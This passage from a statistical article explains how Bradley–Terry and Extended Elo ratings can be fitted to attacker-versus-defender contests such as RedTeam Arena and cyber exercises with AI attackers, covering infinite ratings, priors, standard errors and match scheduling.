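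P(player wins) = exp(p) / (exp(p) + exp(v + w))

The log-odds are p − v − w. LMSYS called this method Extended Elo. After each round, it updates all three numbers using a learning rate η, which plays the same part as K in the Elo update:

p′ = p + η × (result − expected)

v′ = v − η × (result − expected)

w′ = w − η × (result − expected)

Suppose p is 0.5, v is 0.2 and w is 0.3, so the player has an even chance of winning. With η = 0.1, a win raises the player's rating to 0.55 and lowers the model's to 0.15 and the phrase's to 0.25. The log-odds for a rematch rise from 0 to 0.15. Without w, the method is the ordinary Elo update, and a win from even odds would raise the log-odds by only 0.10. Adding the phrase term therefore makes the predictions more sensitive to each result unless the organiser also lowers η.

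LMSYS could have used ordinary Elo by treating every combination of model and phrase as a separate opponent. With 20 models and 50 phrases, that would require 1,000 ratings. Extended Elo rates models and phrases separately, so it needs only 70. Doubling the numbers of models and phrases would quadruple the combinations but only double the separate ratings, so Extended Elo needs even less data by comparison as the game grows. Separate ratings also show whether a combination is hard because of the model or the phrase. Both benefits depend on a phrase adding the same difficulty for every model.

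For a cyber exercise, we can replace the phrase with the network:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = a_i − d_j − n_k

Here n_k is the difficulty of network k for attackers. Suppose an attacker's odds of beating team X are even on network 1 and 3 to 1 on network 2, and its odds of beating team Y on network 1 are 1 to 2. Moving to network 2 triples the attacker's odds, and facing Y instead of X halves them. Its odds of beating Y on network 2 should therefore be 3 to 2, a 60% chance, even though that match never took place.

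The model reduces the number of terms less than in RedTeam Arena because exercises are smaller. With six teams and four networks, it describes 24 combinations using ten terms. With three teams and two networks, it describes six combinations using five terms, so the main benefit in that case is separating the team's contribution from the network's.

Separating a team's strength from its network's difficulty requires at least some teams to defend more than one network. If each company's security team defends only a copy of its own company's network, we can add any amount to a team's strength and subtract it from its network's difficulty without changing any predictions. A high combined score could then mean a skilled team or a well-built network. If every team defends the same network, its difficulty is a constant that becomes part of the other ratings.

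We also can't learn from the network terms whether attacking is easier than defending. In the example above, network 2 is easier to attack than network 1 by ln 3, but we can't tell whether either network favours attackers overall.

### What happened to Extended Elo

In 2024, Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil published the fuller account of the method that LMSYS had promised, *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*. It allows both sides of a match to have several parts, so an analyst could estimate separate terms for an attacker's model, tools and instructions. The analyst can update them after each match or fit all the results at once.

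Researchers who fit all the results at once can add a penalty for large strengths. The penalty ensures a single solution even when the data are sparse, but it can make the ratings look better determined than they are. In the basic two-pool model, a penalty on the sum of squared strengths fixes the zero point by making the strengths add up to zero, but it adds no information about whether the attackers or the rules were responsible for the wins.

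RedTeam Arena updated its ratings after each match. Agent Arena, another project of the time, fitted all its results at once. It ranked AI agents both as whole systems and by their main parts: the language model, the tools and the software framework connecting them (Yekollu, Bohra and colleagues, *A Platform for Evaluating and Comparing LLM Agents*).

A later version of the RedTeam Arena announcement, Arena's *An Open-Source, Community-driven Jailbreaking Platform*, omits the method's formula and calls the result an "Extended Online Arena Score". Arena later released ranking code that includes a related extension of Bradley–Terry, which adjusts chatbot ratings for the style of their answers.

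For its 2026 agent leaderboard, Arena replaced head-to-head votes with a comparison of randomly assigned components. It picks an agent's components at random for each session, then compares how well sessions went with each one, using signals such as whether the user marked the task as a success. Because the assignment is random, no component is favored with easier tasks or better accompanying components, on average over many sessions. At launch, the leaderboard rated only the main language model in each agent.

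Arena recorded 160,480 agent tasks in one week, far more than any live exercise will. Organisers can still apply the same idea by drawing lots to decide which network each team defends and which attacker it faces. With only a few teams, the draw might still be uneven, but it would prevent organisers from consistently giving the strongest teams the easiest networks.

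## What happens when someone wins or loses every match?

Maximum likelihood gives no finite rating to a participant that won all of its matches or lost all of them. It can also fail if one group of participants won every match against the others, even if no participant won or lost all of its matches. These failures are common in small exercises, where a defender may play only four or five matches. An analyst can get finite ratings by adding an assumption about how strong participants usually are, but with so few matches the assumption can decide who ranks first.

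### Why the rating becomes infinite

Suppose an attacker wins all three of its matches, against three defenders with the same rating. The chance of three wins is 75% if the attacker's rating is 400 points above theirs, 97% if it is 800 points above, and 99.7% if it is 1,200 points above. Raising the rating always makes the results more probable, so no finite rating is best. The same is true of an attacker that loses every match, except that lowering its rating makes the results more probable.

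Glickman (2026), in *Regularization in Paired Comparison Models via Pseudo-Games and Phantom Players*, gives the example of a player who beats another five times in a row. The maximum-likelihood estimate of the winner's chance in the next game is then 100%, which is a poor prediction because five games can't show that the loser will never win. An unbeaten attacker with 3 wins also gets the same infinite rating as one with 10, so the ratings can't be used to compare them.

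Software may print a finite rating anyway, but that rating depends on when the program stops. If the defenders' π stays at 1, each round of the simple search described earlier adds 1 to the unbeaten attacker's π. The attacker is then about 800 Elo points above the defenders after 100 rounds and 1,200 after 1,000.

Standard software can give misleading results when a team loses every game. In *Jeffreys-prior penalty, finiteness and shrinkage in binomial-response generalized linear models*, Kosmidis and Firth (2018) fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the first 262 games of the 2014–15 NBA season, in which the Philadelphia 76ers lost all 17 of their games. A standard program put the 76ers 19.24 units (about 3,300 Elo points) below the San Antonio Spurs, with a standard error of 845 units, and gave no warning. A routine test based on these numbers found no evidence that the 76ers were weaker than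 the Spurs, who had won 13 of 17 games.

### Ford's condition

In 1957 the mathematician L. R. Ford Jr. worked out exactly when finite ratings exist. Suppose we draw an arrow from the winner to the loser of every match. Once we fix the zero point, there is exactly one best set of ratings, all of them finite, if and only if we can get from every participant to every other by following the arrows. *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (Han, Luo and Xu, 2026) states the same condition in graph theory terms, as strong connectivity.

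*MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models* (Hunter, 2004) states the condition another way. However we divide the participants into two groups, someone in each group must have beaten someone in the other. To see why, suppose one group won every match against the other. If we add 100 points to every rating in the winning group, the win chances within each group stay the same, and every result between the groups becomes more probable. Adding another 100 points has the same effect, so no finite set of ratings fits the results best.

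A participant who wins or loses every match always breaks the condition, because that participant's arrows all point the same way, either outwards or inwards. The condition is especially hard to meet in a two-pool exercise, where arrows only run between attackers and defenders. With two attackers (A and B), two defenders (X and Y) and one match between each attacker and each defender, there are 16 possible sets of results. Fourteen of them break the condition and so give no finite ratings. In one of the two that meet it, A beats X, X beats B, B beats Y and Y beats A, and in the other all four results are reversed. Everyone finishes with one win and one loss in both cases, so the fit gives all four participants the same rating.

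### When everyone has a win and a loss

Each player's win and loss totals aren't enough to check Ford's condition. Suppose attacker A and defender X split two matches, attacker B and defender Y split two, and A beats Y in the only other match. Everyone has won and lost at least once, but the condition fails because neither B nor Y has beaten A or X.

| Participant | Wins | Losses |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker A | 2 | 1 |
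| Attacker B | 1 | 1 |
| Defender X | 1 | 1 |
| Defender Y | 1 | 2 |

The fit fails even though nobody has a perfect record. The only match between the pair A and X and the pair B and Y was A's win over Y, so neither B nor Y has beaten A or X.

This also follows from the rule that each participant's expected wins must equal its actual wins. X won one of its two matches, both against A, so A and X must have even chances against each other, which gives A one expected win against X. A won two matches, so the other expected win must come from its single match against Y. Its chance of beating Y must then be 100%, which requires an infinite rating gap. The fit also implies that X would always stop B, although X and B never met.

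One more match could fix this. If B played X and won, the arrows would connect all four participants. Each attacker would then have a two-in-three chance of beating each defender, which corresponds to a gap of 120 Elo points. If X won instead, the gap would still be infinite.

### What we can still learn when the fit fails

Even when some ratings are infinite, the results may still support finite comparisons between other participants. Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, give a procedure for finding them. It follows the arrows to find out who can reach whom, then sorts every pair of participants into one of three cases:

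- If each can reach the other, the estimated win chance is between 0 and 100%, and the analyst can calculate it in the usual way.
- If only one can reach the other, its estimated chance of winning is 100%.
- If neither can reach the other, the results don't determine the win chance at all, and any value fits equally well.

The analyst then sets aside the matches whose results have an estimated chance of 100% and fits the model to the rest. In the example above, this leaves the two split pairs, and in each pair, each side has an estimated 50% chance of winning.

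The procedure works unchanged for two pools. Butler and Whelan apply it to sports teams whose home and away strengths differ, treating each team as two participants. Home versions play only away versions, just as attackers play only defenders in a cyber exercise. They also extend the procedure to draws, which require further checks.

Two attackers that have both won every match fall into the third case, since neither can reach the other. The procedure therefore can't rank them, even if they faced the same defenders. If a defender lost only to an unbeaten attacker, the defender will also look unbeaten once the analyst sets that attacker's matches aside.

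To rank everyone together, Butler and Whelan average each participant's estimated chances against all the others, counting undetermined chances as 50%. In the example, A and X score 83%, and B and Y score 17%. In a cyber exercise it would make more sense to average only over the opposing pool, which gives A 75% and B 25%. These percentages are always finite, but the method treats an estimated chance of 100% as reliable. In this example, the whole difference between A and B comes from a single match between A and Y.

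### Events with no common participants

Ford's condition also fails if the match graph is disconnected, for example because two exercises share no participants. Adding the same amount to every rating in one exercise then fits the results equally well, so ratings can't be compared across the two. When a participant wins every match, by contrast, the likelihood keeps rising as the gap between its rating and its opponents' ratings grows.

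Each exercise can still produce good ratings of its own participants. The problem only affects comparisons between exercises, or between unconnected groups within one exercise. At the 2026 CCDC national final, for example, no results link the AI team's rating to the students'.

If only one participant links two exercises, it needs at least one win and one loss in each for the ratings to be comparable. Suppose the same frozen AI attacker wins every match in the first exercise and half of its matches in the second. The first exercise's defenders never beat it, so the fit puts everyone in the second exercise infinitely far above those defenders. An organiser should therefore choose a linking attacker of middling strength, or use several.

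### How often small exercises fail

Fang and colleagues note that Ford's condition is very likely to hold when there are many participants and the match graph connects them well. Most live exercises are much too small for this to help.

Take an exercise with 4 attackers, 5 defenders and one match per pair, and suppose every match is even. A defender wins all four of its matches with probability 1/16 and loses all four with probability 1/16, so it has a perfect record with probability 1/8. The chance that at least one of the five defenders has a perfect record is

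1 − (7/8)^5 = 0.49

There is a 23% chance that at least one attacker wins or loses every match. At least one attacker or defender does so in 60% of the 1,048,576 possible sets of results. Cases where the fit fails even though nobody wins or loses every match add only another 0.2 percentage points. These cases are rare here because every attacker meets every defender, and they become more likely as more pairings are missing from the schedule.

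Assuming that matches are even is also favourable. If attackers win 80% of the time, some defender wins or loses every match in 93% of exercises, usually by losing them all, compared with 49% of exercises if matches are even. Playing each pair twice would lower these figures to 60% and 4%.

If a single attacker plays each defender once, every defender has either won or lost all its matches. The 2026 CCDC western regional had nine such pairings. If its organisers had scored each pairing as a single win or loss, a Bradley–Terry fit would have produced no finite ratings gap between the red team and any defender.

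### Adding a prior for each pool

The usual remedy is a prior, an assumption about plausible strengths that the analyst makes before seeing the results. With a normal prior, the analyst assumes that strengths follow a bell curve. The smaller the curve's standard deviation, the more strongly the prior pulls ratings towards the centre. With a standard deviation of 1, about two-thirds of attackers should be within one unit, or 174 Elo points, of the average.

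The analyst then looks for the ratings that make the results and the strengths most probable together. For an attacker with strength a, measured from the centre of the prior, and spread s, this gives

a / s² = actual wins − expected wins

Without a prior, an attacker's fitted rating has to make its predicted wins equal its actual wins. With a prior, the attacker can win more matches than the formula predicts and still have a finite rating. If it beats three defenders whose strengths we fix at zero, its rating a satisfies a / s² = 3 / (1 + exp(a)), where s is the spread of the prior. With a spread of 1, the solution is a = 0.88, or 153 Elo points.

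| Record | No prior | Spread 1 | Spread 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–0 | Infinite | +70 | +181 |
| 3–0 | Infinite | +153 | +306 |
| 10–0 | Infinite | +284 | +460 |
| 2–1 | +120 | +50 | +88 |
| 9–1 | +382 | +216 | +309 |

With the prior, a 10–0 attacker gets a higher rating than a 3–0 one, because more wins are stronger evidence. The prior also lowers ratings that were already finite, especially those based on few matches.

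Doubling the spread doubles the 3–0 attacker's rating and can change the ranking. With a spread of 1, the 9–1 attacker is well ahead of the 3–0 attacker. With a spread of 2 they are almost level, and with a spread of 3 the 3–0 attacker leads by 408 to 343. The analyst should choose the spread before the exercise and check how much the ranking changes under other reasonable values.

A full fit also adjusts the defenders' ratings. If three defenders play only this attacker, once each, and both pools have a spread of 1, the attacker is rated +136 and each defender −45. The gap is 181 points rather than 153 because the defenders' losses lower their ratings.

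Attackers and defenders need separate priors. A single prior for everyone assumes that the average attacker and the average defender are evenly matched, which is wrong if the rules favour one side. The analyst can avoid this by adding the constant m from the two-pool model and estimating it from the results. Each pool's prior can also have its own spread. The fit then gives finite ratings as long as each side wins at least one match in the exercise.

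Whelan (2017), in *Prior Distributions for the Bradley-Terry Model of Paired Comparisons*, sets four requirements for a fair prior in sport. It should treat all teams alike, treat wins and losses symmetrically, have probabilities that add up to one, and keep the same assumptions about existing teams when another is added. Normal priors meet all four. A flat prior, which treats every strength as equally plausible, doesn't add up to one. Its most probable ratings are the maximum likelihood estimates, so it doesn't prevent infinite ratings. In a cyber exercise, the prior should treat teams alike within each pool, which would rule out giving a newer AI model a higher starting point because of its reputation.

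### Priors as imaginary matches

Glickman describes two ways to get a similar effect by adding imaginary results, which may be easier to explain to exercise participants. One is to invent a "phantom player" of strength zero and give every real participant an equal number of wins and losses against it, which can be fractions of a match. A normal prior with spread s has roughly the same effect as 2/s² wins and 2/s² losses, so a spread of 1 is like two wins and two losses, and a spread of 2 is like half a win and half a loss. Adding two of each gives the 3–0 attacker a record of 5–2 and a rating of +159 points, close to the +153 from the normal prior. Two pools would need two phantoms, one defending and one attacking.

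Glickman's other method adds a fraction of a win and a fraction of a loss to every pair of participants. The analyst can choose the fraction by deciding what chance of winning the next match a 1–0 record should imply. For a 75% chance, the fraction is one half. But the added results draw ratings closer together, and their total effect grows with the number of participants, so adding a team that never plays would bring everyone else's ratings closer together. This breaks Whelan's fourth requirement, which the phantom player method meets.

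### Setting the strength from the data

A ridge penalty subtracts a multiple of the sum of squared strengths from the log-likelihood, which is equivalent to putting a normal prior on the strengths. Analysts often choose the multiple by cross-validation. They hide some matches, fit the model to the rest with various multiples, and keep the multiple whose fit best predicts the hidden results.

Glickman used cross-validation to set the penalty strength, using all 2,430 games of the 2025 Major League Baseball season. Every team had wins and losses, so the ratings would have been finite without a penalty, but the resulting penalty was still strong. It was equivalent to adding 40 wins and 40 losses against a phantom player to each team's record of about 162 real games. The penalty lowered the best team's estimated chance of beating the worst from 80% to 71%.

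Varin and Firth (2024), in *Tractable Ridge Regression for Paired Comparisons*, give a faster method that needs only a count. It looks at every two matches that share a participant. If strengths vary widely, a participant that wins one match will tend to win the other. Let c be the number of times the shared participant won both or lost both, and d the number of times it won one and lost the other. Then

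τ = (c − d) / (c + d)

λ = (1 − 2 sin(πτ/2)) / sin(πτ/2)

where π is the usual constant, 3.14, and λ is the strength of the penalty. The corresponding spread is 1/√λ, on the scale of the Thurstone–Mosteller model. Multiplying by about 1.7 converts it to log-odds.

For small data sets, Varin and Firth add twice the number of participants to the denominator of τ. If 4 attackers each play 5 defenders once, the exercise has 70 pairs of matches that share a participant. If c is 42 and d is 28, the spread is about 270 Elo points without the adjustment and 210 with it.

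In simulated tournaments with 20 participants and few matches, maximum likelihood predicted the remaining results worse than a forecast that ignored who was playing. The ridge method predicted better than maximum likelihood in every setting tested, and still did fairly well with only four matches per participant. The same pattern appeared in 28 seasons of English Premier League football, especially in predictions of the rest of a season from only its first 10 or 15 weeks.

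These tests had at least 20 participants, though, and the formula fails more easily with fewer. When c is at least twice d, it sets the penalty to zero, and the infinite ratings return. This can happen even if all attackers are equally strong and so are all defenders. If attackers win 80% of matches, a shared participant will have the same result in both matches 68% of the time, so c will be more than twice d on average. Varin and Firth have a version that accounts for one side having an advantage, and a cyber exercise would need to use it.

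Glickman warns that very small or one-sided data sets may also contain too little information for cross-validation to choose a stable penalty, and suggests relying on expert judgement or a prior with a specified spread instead. That is probably the better option for an exercise with 20 matches. Past exercises with similar participants could help the organisers choose the spread.

### Firth's penalty

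The statistician David Firth proposed a different penalty in 1993, which doesn't require the analyst to choose a spread. We learn more about strength from a match between equals than from one whose result is almost certain, so the penalty favours ratings under which the matches played would have been informative over ratings that make every result almost certain. Formally, it adds half the logarithm of the determinant of the information matrix to the log-likelihood. The determinant measures how precisely the matches can determine all the ratings together.

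For one attacker facing defenders fixed at zero, this is the same as adding half a win and half a loss. The 3–0 attacker's odds become 3.5 to 0.5, or 7 to 1, which is +338 points. A 10–0 attacker gets +529. These figures are a little higher than those from a normal prior with a spread of 2. The 3–0 attacker ranks slightly above the 9–1 attacker, by 338 to 321, so the ranking still depends on the method, even when there is no spread to choose.

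Kosmidis and Firth prove that Firth's penalty produces finite ratings whenever the match graph is connected. The penalty gave the 76ers a finite rating with a finite standard error. It also predicted better than maximum likelihood in all 28 of Varin and Firth's football seasons. It usually predicted less well than their ridge method, because it pulls ratings towards the centre less than small data sets require. The penalty is therefore a reasonable default when the analyst has no basis for choosing a spread, but a well-chosen normal prior should predict better.

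### What a prior cannot do

If the match graph is in separate pieces, Firth's penalty can't place them on one scale. A normal prior can, but the comparison between the pieces then depends only on the prior.

Suppose attacker A wins 8 of 10 matches against team X in one exercise, and attacker C wins 5 of 10 against team Z in another exercise with no participants in common. With both pools centred at zero and a spread of 1, the fit puts A at +94 and C at 0. Ranking A above C depends on assuming that X and Z come from the same population of teams, and so are equally strong on average. If Z is actually 400 points stronger than X, C is about 160 points stronger than A.

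More matches within each exercise would not correct the mistake. If the win rates stayed at 80% and 50%, A's lead would settle at 120 points, and even that figure depends on assuming that attackers and defenders vary equally. The lead would settle at 48 points if the analyst gave defenders a spread of 2 and attackers a spread of 1, and at 193 if the spreads were swapped.

Glickman recommends the phantom player for putting disconnected competitors on a common scale. This gives every participant a rating, but the two exercises are then linked only by imaginary matches against that player. That may be reasonable if the organisers assigned participants to the exercises at random, because the groups should then be similar on average, but not if one exercise invited national response teams and the other invited students.

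Analysts should therefore check the match graph before fitting a prior, because the ratings will look complete even if the groups share no opponents. If the graph is disconnected, they should publish a separate list of ratings for each group or run some matches between the groups.

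## How precise are ratings from a few matches, and which matches should be played?

Ratings from a dozen matches are usually uncertain by hundreds of Elo points, even when the match graph is connected and every rating is finite. For an attacker that has played ten matches against evenly matched defenders of known strength, the standard error (the typical distance between an estimate and the true value) is about 110 points. About 95% of estimates normally fall within two standard errors of the true value, so this attacker's true rating could easily be 200 points above or below its estimate.

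Organisers can rarely add many matches, but they can choose who plays whom. With six attackers, 12 matches on a good schedule can give ratings as precise as those from 36 matches on a poor one.

### How much one match tells us

Suppose an attacker plays n matches against defenders whose strengths we already know, and has a chance p of winning each one. If the attacker were stronger by a small amount δ, in log-odds, it would win about n × p(1 − p) × δ more matches on average. Its actual number of wins also varies by luck, with a standard deviation of √(n × p(1 − p)). Dividing the luck by the number of extra wins per unit of strength gives the standard error of the estimated strength:

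standard error = 1 / √(n × p(1 − p))

In ten even matches, for example, expected wins rise at a rate of 2.5 per unit of strength, and the number of wins has a standard deviation of about 1.6 due to chance. The standard error of the strength estimate is therefore 1.6/2.5, or about 0.63 units, which is about 110 Elo points.

Statisticians call p(1 − p) the information in one match. It is largest in an even match, where it equals one quarter. If all n matches are even, the standard error is 2/√n units, or about 347/√n Elo points, which is 155 points for 5 matches, 110 for 10 and 35 for 100. Halving the error takes four times as many matches.

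Lopsided matches tell us less, because we could have guessed the result. The table shows how much less.

| Gap in Elo points | Favourite's chance | Information, compared with an even match | Standard error after 10 matches | Matches needed to equal 10 even ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100% | 110 | 10 |
| 100 | 64% | 92% | 114 | 11 |
| 200 | 76% | 73% | 129 | 14 |
| 400 | 91% | 33% | 191 | 30 |
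| 600 | 97% | 12% | 319 | 84 |

A match between opponents 100 points apart gives almost as much information about their ratings as an even match. At 400 points apart, it gives only a third as much on average, because an upset would be very informative but is rare. With a gap of 600 points, the favourite has a 73% chance of winning all ten matches in a ten-match series. If that happens, maximum likelihood gives no finite rating.

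If attackers win 90% of their matches, every standard error is two-thirds larger than at even odds. Organisers can make matches more even by changing the time limit or the rule for what counts as a win. A few trial runs before the event would show whether the rule needs adjusting.

Comparing two attackers is harder than rating one, because both ratings contain errors. If each has n even matches against known opponents, the standard error of the gap between their ratings is 491/√n points. Each attacker would need about 190 matches to give an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 100 points at the usual 5% significance level. A gap of 400 points would take only about 16 matches each, if the defenders' ratings were midway between the attackers'. So a small exercise can tell a very strong attacker from a weak one, but it can't rank attackers of similar strength.

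### Comparisons through shared opponents

The formula above assumes we know the defenders' strengths. In a real exercise we have to estimate them from the same few matches, which adds error. The total error depends on the shape of the match graph, and we can calculate it by treating the graph as an electrical circuit.

We can treat the matches as an electrical circuit in which each pairing is a wire. A wire's conductance, meaning how easily current flows through it, is the number of matches times p(1 − p), where p is the probability that one side wins. Its resistance is one divided by the conductance, so a single even match has a resistance of 4. We add resistances for wires joined end to end and conductances for wires side by side. The effective resistance between two participants is the resistance of the whole circuit measured between them. It approximates the variance of their estimated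 rating difference in log-odds units, so the standard error in Elo points is about 174 times its square root.

Bailey and Cameron (2011) explain this rule in *Using graphs to find the best block designs* for experiments such as crop trials, where the result is a measurement with constant random error. In those experiments, the variance is exactly proportional to the resistance. For wins and losses, the rule holds only approximately, and the conductances depend on the true win chances, which analysts have to estimate.

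Suppose attackers A and B each play one even match against the same defender. Each match adds 4 to the variance of the estimated gap between A and B, measured in log-odds. The total variance is 8, so the standard error is 174 × √8, or 491 Elo points, where 174 converts log-odds to Elo points. If A and B each play one even match against each of six defenders, the estimate averages six independent comparisons. The variance falls to 8/6, or 1.33, and the standard error to 201 points.

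The circuit also shows which matches affect a comparison. Suppose a third attacker, C, plays the same six defenders. When we connect a battery between A and B, C and all the defenders are at the same voltage, so no current flows through C's wires. C's matches therefore don't reduce the standard error of the rating gap between A and B, at least when all matches are even.

Participants can be close together in the graph but hard to compare. Bailey and Cameron give an example with ten participants and 14 matches, in which two participants play only one match each, both against the same opponent. These two are two steps apart, but the effective resistance between them is higher than between some pairs four steps apart. At even odds, the standard errors would be 491 points for the close pair and 470 for one of the distant pairs.

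Only rating differences have meaning, so a standard error always applies to a pair of participants. A published list should give errors for the comparisons readers are likely to make, such as between the top two attackers, but ordinary Elo lists give no errors. *The Glicko-2 System for Rating Players in Head-to-Head Competition* (Glickman, 2000) says Elo's fundamental weakness is that it treats every player's rating as equally precise.

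### Six schedules of 12 matches

The table compares schedules of 12 matches, assuming that both sides are equally likely to win each match. In all but the fourth and sixth schedules, each attacker plays each defender once. In the ring, each attacker plays two defenders, each defender plays two attackers, and the matches form a single loop.

| Schedule | Matches per attacker | Standard error of the gap between two attackers | Fewest cancelled matches that could disconnect the graph |
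|---|---|---|---|
| 2 attackers, 6 defenders | 6 | 201 | 2 |
| 3 attackers, 4 defenders | 4 | 246 | 3 |
| 4 attackers, 3 defenders | 3 | 284 | 3 |
| 4 attackers, 4 defenders, each attacker skipping a different one | 3 | 301 | 3 |
| 6 attackers, 2 defenders | 2 | 347 | 2 |
| 6 attackers, 6 defenders, in a ring | 2 | 449 to 602 | 2 |

Entering fewer attackers gives each one more matches, which reduces the error in the ratings. An organiser who mainly wants to know whether a new AI attacker is stronger than the previous one should enter only those two.

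Shared opponents also affect precision. The last two schedules have the same number of attackers and the same number of matches per attacker, but the errors in the ring are 29% to 73% larger. Neighbouring attackers in the ring share one defender, so a path of two matches with a resistance of 8 connects them. The only other path goes through ten matches around the rest of the ring and has a resistance of 40. Together, the two paths have a resistance of 6.67, which gives a standard error of 449 points. For attackers on opposite sides of the ring, both paths go through six matches and the standard error is 602 points.

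The best schedule also depends on which comparisons the organiser needs. With 2 attackers and 6 defenders, the error is 201 points between the attackers and 347 between two defenders. With 4 of each, it is 301 points for both kinds of comparison. In Bailey and Cameron's ranking of schedules with eight participants and 12 matches, the schedule with 4 of each has a smaller average variance across all pairs than the one with 2 attackers and 6 defenders. Of the schedules in which everyone plays three matches, only one is better, by a margin too small to matter in practice, and it can't be used in a cyber exercise because some attackers would have to play each other.

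The last column matters because live exercises lose matches to crashed servers and broken tools. Bailey and Cameron call this figure the breakdown number, and in their comparison the schedules with the highest breakdown number were also the most precise. If it is 1, a single match connects two parts of the graph. Any comparison between those parts then has a standard error of at least 347 points. Because that match has only one winner, maximum likelihood will always put one part infinitely far above the other.

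Minimising the average variance can produce a schedule in which most participants play only one match. For 12 participants and 12 matches, Bailey and Cameron prove that a ring is not the best schedule by this measure. One of the best has four participants playing in a square and the other eight each playing one match against the same member of the square. With separate pools of attackers and defenders, this could mean ten attackers and two defenders. Such a schedule would work for crop trials, but in a cyber exercise eight of the attackers would each have a single win or a single loss as their whole record. Bailey and Cameron report evidence that these uneven schedules stop being the best once each participant plays more matches, and that balanced schedules then do well. An exercise should therefore give every participant at least three or four matches, or include fewer participants.

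### Using what is already known about strength

The table assumes even matches, but organisers often have a rough idea of strengths from earlier tests. Suppose attacker A is 400 points stronger than attacker B, and each will play six matches against the same defenders. If the defenders' strength is midway between A's and B's, the standard error of the estimated gap between A and B is 235 points. If the defenders are as strong as A, the standard error rises to 285 points, because B then loses nearly every match.

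Statisticians have worked out the best schedules for participants whose strengths are known. Kahle, Röttger and Schwabe (2019), in *The semi-algebraic geometry of optimal designs for the Bradley-Terry model*, consider schedules with only as many different pairings as are needed to connect everyone. They prove that if such a schedule minimizes the joint uncertainty in all the ratings, its pairings form a chain. Since even matches are the most informative, each participant in the chain should play those closest to it in strength. *Optimal designs for discrete choice models via graph Laplacians* (2022) shows that the best schedule can leave some pairings with no matches.

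These results support avoiding lopsided pairings, but a chain would be risky for an exercise. A comparison between its two ends depends on every pairing in between, so the errors add up. The calculation also requires knowing the strengths, which the exercise is meant to measure. A schedule in which all attackers play the same few defenders, chosen for their middling strength, is less sensitive to mistakes.

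### Do these formulas hold for a dozen matches?

Two recent theorems support these formulas, but both apply only to large samples. In October 2026, Han and colleagues proved that the error in an estimated rating difference follows a bell curve whose variance is the effective resistance. Their result holds for match graphs of almost any shape, provided the graph is large and well enough connected. Earlier results mostly required random pairings or a similar number of matches for every participant.

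For the graph to be "well enough connected", its spectral gap must be much larger than the fourth power of the logarithm of the number of participants, and larger still for pairs with a very small effective resistance. The spectral gap is low when only a few matches connect large parts of the graph. With 2 attackers, 6 defenders and 12 even matches, the spectral gap is 0.5 and the fourth power of the logarithm is about 19, so the theorem does not apply to this schedule, although the formula may still be a reasonable guide.

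Peng and colleagues proved a similar result for two pools, the sparse Rasch model, in 2025. They assume that each possible pairing takes place at random with the same probability and that both pools grow together. Under those conditions, the variance of a rating difference is approximately

1 / (information in i's matches) + 1 / (information in j's matches)

where the information is the sum of p(1 − p) over all of a participant's matches. For two attackers in even matches, this gives a standard error of 347 × √(1/n_i + 1/n_j) points, where n_i and n_j are their numbers of matches. The formula is easy to use, and it gives the correct 201 and 246 points for the first two schedules in the table. But it gives 347 points for every pair of attackers in the ring, where the true resistance implies 449 to 602. It counts only how many matches each attacker played, not how those matches connect. Large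 random schedules are almost never shaped like a ring, so the theorem doesn't have to deal with this case. Han and colleagues prove that when each pair meets at most once, effective resistance is never below this kind of simple estimate, apart from a small correction for pairs that have met.

Han and colleagues also tested their theory by simulating results from known ratings, using the real schedule of 124,005 men's professional tennis matches among 1,076 players. They checked how often the 95% confidence intervals contained the true rating difference. For nine selected pairs, including four who had never met, the rate was between 93.6% and 96.4%. The simulation assumed that the Bradley–Terry model was correct, so it tested the standard-error formula, not whether tennis results fit the model. Even with 45 years of matches, the standard errors ranged from 17 to 111 Elo points, depending on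 the pair.

With only 12 matches, there are 4,096 possible sets of results, and the circuit calculation doesn't account for how many of them give no finite estimate of the gaps between attackers. If 2 evenly matched attackers each play 6 defenders, the gap between the attackers has a finite estimate in 66% of cases. With 3 attackers and 4 defenders, all the gaps between attackers are finite in 46%. In the ring, they are finite in only 2 of the 4,096 cases, when every participant beats the next one round the loop. Everyone then has one win and one loss, and all the ratings are equal. Without a prior, results from the ring therefore can never establish that one attacker is better than another, and the ring's standard errors of 449 to 602 points understate the uncertainty.

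Organisers can check a planned schedule the same way before the event. They choose plausible strengths, simulate the schedule a few thousand times, and see how often the fitted ratings rank the attackers correctly. This accounts for small samples, which the theorems don't.

### Errors that more defenders don't fix

Small samples also produce bias, so estimates are wrong in the same direction on average. As in the earlier example, ordinary maximum likelihood doubles the estimated gap between two attackers that each play every defender once. It also doubles the random error in that estimate, so the standard error is about 401 points, compared with 201 for conditional maximum likelihood.

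Han and colleagues calculated how the bias shrinks with repeated matches. In their example, two attackers are 241 points apart, all N defenders are midway between them, and every pairing plays L matches. The estimated gap is too large by about 130/L points on average, regardless of N, and its standard error is about 521/√(N × L) points.

With 6 defenders and 5 matches per pairing, the bias is about 26 points and the standard error about 95, so chance is the larger source of error. With 600 defenders, the bias is still 26 points but the standard error is only 10, so an analyst who looked only at the standard error would be too confident in a biased estimate. Live exercises have far too few defenders for this to happen, but it could happen in a large online contest where hundreds of people each defend against the same two AI attackers.

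Uneven schedules can have a similar effect. In another simulation, Han and colleagues gave 20 of 8,192 participants many more matches than the rest. The average error in the rating differences among those 20 fell from 59 Elo points to 7, but their confidence intervals contained the true values much less often than they should have. Fang and colleagues explain that participants with few matches can limit the accuracy of ratings for those with many, so most theorems require participants to have fairly similar numbers of matches.

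Several methods avoid estimating every defender's strength separately. According to *Item Response Theory* (2021), a review of statistical methods for tests, analysts usually prefer marginal maximum likelihood to a joint fit when rating test questions. In an exercise, this would mean treating the defenders' strengths as draws from a common distribution. Another method, conditional maximum likelihood, can run into numerical problems if many pairings are missing. In *Random pairing MLE for estimation of item parameters in Rasch model* (2024), Yang and Ma propose an alternative for tests where each person answers only a few questions. In an exercise, their method would randomly pair up each defender's matches against different attackers, turn each pair into a comparison between the two attackers, and rate the attackers from those comparisons alone.

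### Repeated runs against one team

In the circuit calculation, six matches against one team give the same precision as one match against each of six teams. Two attackers that each play the same team six times have a resistance of 4/6 + 4/6 between them, which again gives a standard error of 201 points. This would save organisers a lot of work, because restarting an AI agent is much easier than recruiting another team.

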